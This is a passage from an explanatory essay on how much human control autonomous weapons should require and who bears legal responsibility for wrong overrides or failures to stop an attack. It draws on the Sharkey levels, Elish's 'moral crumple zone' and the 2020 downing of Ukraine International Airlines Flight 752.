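Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single rule for all weapons. They adapt the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale and suggest when each level would be acceptable.

| Level | Who decides | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
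| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Targets planned in advance, or places such as deserts and the high seas where a person confirms there are no civilians |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can abort | Defence of occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never |

States would have to agree on each exception to the default. A weapon that loiters, learns or works in a swarm would be a case for more human control. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, similarly would prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop but might accept some with a human on the loop under restrictive conditions.

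This approach doesn't require more of a ship's crew than they can do in 20 seconds. It also gives people more authority where they have time to use it, such as over a munition that searches a road for 40 minutes. But the level has to suit the surroundings as well as the type of weapon. Level 4 would have seemed acceptable for the Patriots of 2003 because they were defending occupied sites, but the airspace was full of friendly aircraft. An enemy can also influence the level by attacking so fast that the crew has to switch to automatic fire, and then sending a decoy.

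The ban on level 5 can also lead to deaths. Suppose a munition with a human in the loop finds a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town, but jamming prevents the operator from approving the attack. The munition holds fire, as the rule requires, and the rockets kill people it could have saved. The rule may still be right, because software that could attack without approval would also make mistakes elsewhere, but its supporters should take those deaths into account.

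### A veto for each side

Another compromise lets either the person or the software block an attack. If the weapon chooses the target, this works much like the stop-only rule. But when a person aims the weapon, the software could also intervene, for example to prevent a pilot from bombing a marked hospital. Arkin and colleagues suggest that their advisory program could also help operators of remotely controlled robots.

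Giving both the person and the software a veto works well if they make different mistakes. Suppose the software would wrongly approve 2% of attacks on civilian objects and the person 5%. If their errors are independent, both would approve only 0.1%. But if each also wrongly rejects 10% of real targets, together they reject 19%. A ship under attack would then hold fire against 19 of every 100 missiles, instead of 10 with a single veto. If the person and the software rely on the same poor image, they may make the same mistakes, and the second veto adds little protection.

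The software's veto fails when its information is wrong or out of date. An enemy might empty a hospital, fire rockets from its courtyard, and continue after being warned to stop. The hospital may then have lost its legal protection, but the pilot's software still lists it as a prohibited target and blocks the attack. An enemy who learned that the software blocks attacks on hospitals could also paint red crosses on its launchers to protect them.

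Under Arkin's two-person procedure, the pilot and a superior could agree to overrule the software's veto, so the veto would only delay a strike they both wanted. The procedure would work against a launcher that will still be there in ten minutes, but not against one that is about to fire.

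## Who is responsible for a wrong override or a failure to intervene?

A person with final authority over an autonomous weapon can wrongly stop an attack or wrongly let one go ahead. International criminal law almost never punishes the first mistake, and it punishes the second only under narrow conditions. Armed forces can cover the remaining cases with their own disciplinary rules, but badly chosen penalties would make supervisors worse at their job.

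### Four cases

Suppose a boat is speeding towards the harbour gun's pier, and the operator can veto the shot.

| | The boat carries fleeing workers | The boat carries explosives |
|---|---|---|
| The operator stops the gun | Right, and no liability | Wrong, but not a war crime, though possibly a breach of orders |
| The operator leaves the gun alone | Wrong, and possibly a war crime | Right, and no liability |

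The table sorts the cases by how they turned out, but the law judges a decision on the information the person had, or should have obtained, at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway because he had honestly believed that Soviet forces were about to pursue his retreating troops, although they were not. On the same principle, an operator who connects the boat with the fire at the fuel depot and vetoes the shot has decided reasonably, even if the boat then blows up a ship. An operator who sleeps while the gun destroys a real attacker has done no harm, but could still be punished for sleeping on watch.

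Wrongly stopping an attack isn't a war crime because the law of war limits attacks but doesn't require them. An operator who overrides the weapon by ordering it to fire has the same legal responsibilities as any other attacker.

### When failing to stop a weapon is a war crime

Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. To convict an operator who failed to stop it, a prosecutor would have to establish four things:

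1. Failing to act can count as committing the crime. The treaties describe these crimes as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. Most national laws treat an omission as an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm, and Additional Protocol I tells states to repress serious breaches that result from such omissions. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), has no such clause. Its drafters deleted one, and scholars disagree about what that means.
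2. The operator had a duty to act. Article 57 is the likeliest source, though a defence lawyer could argue that someone who only monitors an attack isn't carrying it out. Breaching Article 57 is not a war crime in itself.
3. The operator was able to stop the attack.
4. The operator had a guilty mind.

The guilty mind is often the hardest element to prove. If the operator recognises the bus and is practically certain that the weapon will hit it, both treaties cover the case. If the operator sees that it might be a bus and takes the risk, the answer depends on the treaty. Lawyers have read the protocol's requirement that an act be "wilful" to include recklessness. But the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, and in the Katanga case the ICC declined to hold people liable when they foresee a risk and accept it, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*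 (2025). An operator who honestly mistakes the bus for a tank does not intend to attack civilians, so would not normally be a war criminal under either treaty.

These rules give operators a reason not to watch closely. An operator who notices the bus risks prosecution if the attack goes ahead, while one who never looks at the screen probably doesn't. Militaries have to correct this by disciplining operators who fail to watch.

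Commanders can be criminally responsible if they knew or should have known that their forces were about to commit crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. But somebody must have committed a crime. Rethinking SLIC, a research project on liability for international crimes, points out that a weapon's wrong attack might not count as one because a weapon can't form criminal intent. Jensen and Sharp add in their Lieber Institute article that commanders who can't switch a weapon off can't be responsible when it goes wrong. That is fair for the malfunction itself, but the commander still chose to launch a weapon that nobody could stop.

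*Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2023) proposes a treaty obligation to ensure human control, partly so that someone can be held responsible. Until such an obligation exists, the state is often easier to hold responsible than an individual. SIPRI (2022) explains that a state is responsible when its agents breach its international obligations, even if none of them is convicted.

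### Should armed forces punish wrong overrides?

Jensen and Sharp propose that anyone who re-enters the decision and makes the result worse should bear responsibility for it, unless the intervention was justified in the circumstances. They don't propose a matching penalty for an operator who should have intervened but didn't.

The exception is fair, but it leaves the operator at risk because someone else will later decide what was justified. Suppose the operator thinks an attack has a 20% chance of being wrong. If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as stopping a right one, the operator should stop any attack with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, including this one. But there is an 80% chance that stopping it is a mistake. If investigators judge one in ten such mistakes to be unjustified, the operator has an 8% chance of being punished for stopping the attack and no chance of being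 punished for doing nothing. Operators who worry about their careers will defer to the machine, the habit Jensen and Sharp want armed forces to overcome.

The problem appears in their own example, where they write that Petrov would have acted within the law if he had passed on the alarm as real. Under their rule, he could have been punished only for contradicting the computer.

An operator who thinks only about penalties will abort when:

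chance it is wrong × expected penalty for letting it happen > chance it is right × expected penalty for stopping it

The expected penalty is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. To get such an operator to use the 10% threshold, the expected penalty for wrongly doing nothing would have to be nine times the expected penalty for wrongly aborting. No armed force could set penalties this precisely, especially since it often can't find out whether an abort was wrong.

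The opposite rule would punish operators only for wrongly failing to intervene. They would then have a reason to stop any attack they doubted even slightly, and a ship's crew could die as a result. The rule would also punish operators for missing things they had no time to see.

A better rule would protect operators who abort an attack in good faith for a reason they can state, even if that reason proves wrong. Many airlines have a similar policy for pilots who abandon a landing. Operators would still be penalized for sabotage, and for ignoring clear evidence that an attack was wrong when they had time to stop it. The rule would not protect ordering an attack, because an honest mistake there can kill civilians directly.

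This rule would probably cause more false alarms. An armed force can deal with them by retraining or reassigning operators who do badly in simulator tests, without punishing anyone. The rule is hardest to defend on a ship under missile attack, where an abort made in good faith can kill the operator's own crew. A navy could therefore specify in advance which reasons justify stopping a shot, such as a friendly identification signal.

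### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had almost no control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, though, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. The stall warning stopped at the most extreme angle and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The French inquiry listed the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, and Airbus had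 already begun replacing sensors because of icing, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

Elish notes that under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does, only the pilot can have failed. A supervisor would be in the same position if a weapon's certificate required a five-second veto window and nobody had checked whether five seconds was enough.

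Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its technicians that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

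An operator deserves blame for a missed abort only if the display showed the problem, the stop control worked, and the operator had the training, authority and time to use it. The supervisor in the earlier time budget needed 25 seconds to veto a shot but had only 20 against the faster missile. It would be unfair to blame that supervisor, and the people who approved the arrangement should answer for it.

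An operator who has only a few seconds to act can still be responsible if the decision has already been made. When headquarters orders a ceasefire, for example, the operator only has to press a button. An operator may also be responsible for an earlier choice they had plenty of time to consider, such as leaving the gun in automatic mode against orders.

Investigators could test whether a task was reasonable by replaying the recorded engagement to 20 other trained operators without telling them how it ended. If 18 of them also fail to stop the attack, the task was probably unreasonable. Withholding the outcome would also protect the original operator from hindsight bias.

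### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A person, not the Tor-M1 missile system, decided to fire, but the case shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility between an operator, a faulty machine and the people in charge.

About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it expected retaliation. It placed air defence units near the airport but kept the airspace over Tehran open. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) reconstructs what followed, relying on Iran's own reports for much of the timing:

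- 06:12: The airliner takes off with both civilian and military clearance.
- 06:13:56: The operator detects it and probably mistakes it for a cruise missile.
- 06:14:19: According to Iran, he tries to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message doesn't get through.
- 06:14:39: Having received no reply, he fires.
- 06:14:56: The cockpit recorder picks up a sound like a detonation.
- 06:15:09: He fires a second missile.
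- 06:18:23: The aircraft hits the ground.

Iran's explanation was that the system was misaligned by 105 degrees, so an aircraft coming from the airport to the south-east would have seemed to approach from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. Experts consulted by the Canadian team thought this was possible, but said it should not have affected how the system measured the plane's speed or climb. They also thought the operator could probably have stopped a missile from hitting by cutting off its radar guidance in flight.

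An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but by Iran's own timings he fired 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft and again 30 seconds later. Iran also said its procedures required approval before firing, so the operator should not have fired when he heard nothing from the coordination centre.

The Canadian team accepted that the operator had probably made a mistake and found no evidence of a planned attack on an airliner, but it also blamed his superiors. Nine flights had left the airport earlier that morning, so the unit's command had repeated chances to notice the misalignment. Senior officials had judged the risk of misidentification to be low and had not warned airlines. Canada lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations, and outsiders can't check the classified material its team used. However, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final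 safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) similarly found Iran's account plausible but unsupported by evidence.

UN News (2021) reports that Agnès Callamard, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, spent six months on her own inquiry. According to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2021), she concluded that even the mistakes Iran admitted suggested at least a "reckless disregard for standard procedures".

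In April 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced ten members of the armed forces over the 2020 downing of a Ukrainian jet. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that the missile system's commander received 13 years, of which ten are enforceable, and the others received one to three years. Dawn's *Iran court jails 10 troops over 2020 Ukraine jet downing* quotes the judiciary's website as saying that the commander fired both missiles "contrary to orders". The website also said he mistakenly believed the target was hostile, according to *Iran Sentences 10 Military Members To Prison*. That belief would make it hard to convict him of intentionally attacking civilians, but it doesn't excuse firing without permission.

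The commander doesn't fit Elish's description well, because he had real control. Punishing him could be fair, but focusing on him would protect the people who put his unit beside an open airport. The court also convicted nine others, but Human Rights Watch describes a trial without any transparency, in which the authorities gave the families no details of the investigation.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain have also brought a case against Iran itself before the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. In March 2025 ICAO's council rejected Iran's objections to hearing the case, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice (ICJ, 2025). *The Case Timeline*, published by the families' association PS752 Justice, reports that the four states have since filed their written response.

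### Records that investigators would need

Iran did not give the Canadian team access to the missile unit's recorders, so the team couldn't establish what the operator saw or whether he tried to call for approval. To judge an override or a failure to override, investigators would need at least the following.

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The display exactly as the operator saw it | Whether the signs of a mistake were visible |
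| Sensor data, software version and target settings | Whether the weapon misidentified the target, and why |
| Alerts and the time of each | How long the operator had |
| Commands sent by the console and received by the weapon | Whether the operator acted too late or the link failed |
| Radio calls and messages | What others knew and whether they passed it on |
| Equipment status | Whether the crew could have noticed a fault, such as a misaligned radar |
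| Orders, operating mode and workload | Whether commanders left the operator able to intervene |

The clocks on the console and the gun must agree. Suppose the console records a stop command at 14:05:10 and the gun records its first shot at 14:05:11. If the gun's clock is two seconds fast, the gun fired one second before the command, even though the operator seems from the records to have acted in time.

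The system should also keep recording when the operator does nothing, or there will be no evidence of what the operator could have seen. A loitering munition destroys its onboard data when it explodes, so it should transmit that data while it has a link, and the crew's console should keep a copy. Operators can record their reasons by speaking aloud during an engagement, or immediately afterwards if there is no time.

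Crews may be tempted to get rid of recordings that could send them to prison. Civil aviation reduces this problem by keeping safety investigations, which don't aim to assign blame, separate from any prosecution. Investigators must also be independent of the people they investigate. Iran's accident board belonged to the ministry responsible for civil aviation, and the board treated the military's actions as outside its remit. In 2026, after the families had campaigned for six years, ICAO's council adopted new rules on conflicts of interest in air accident investigations.
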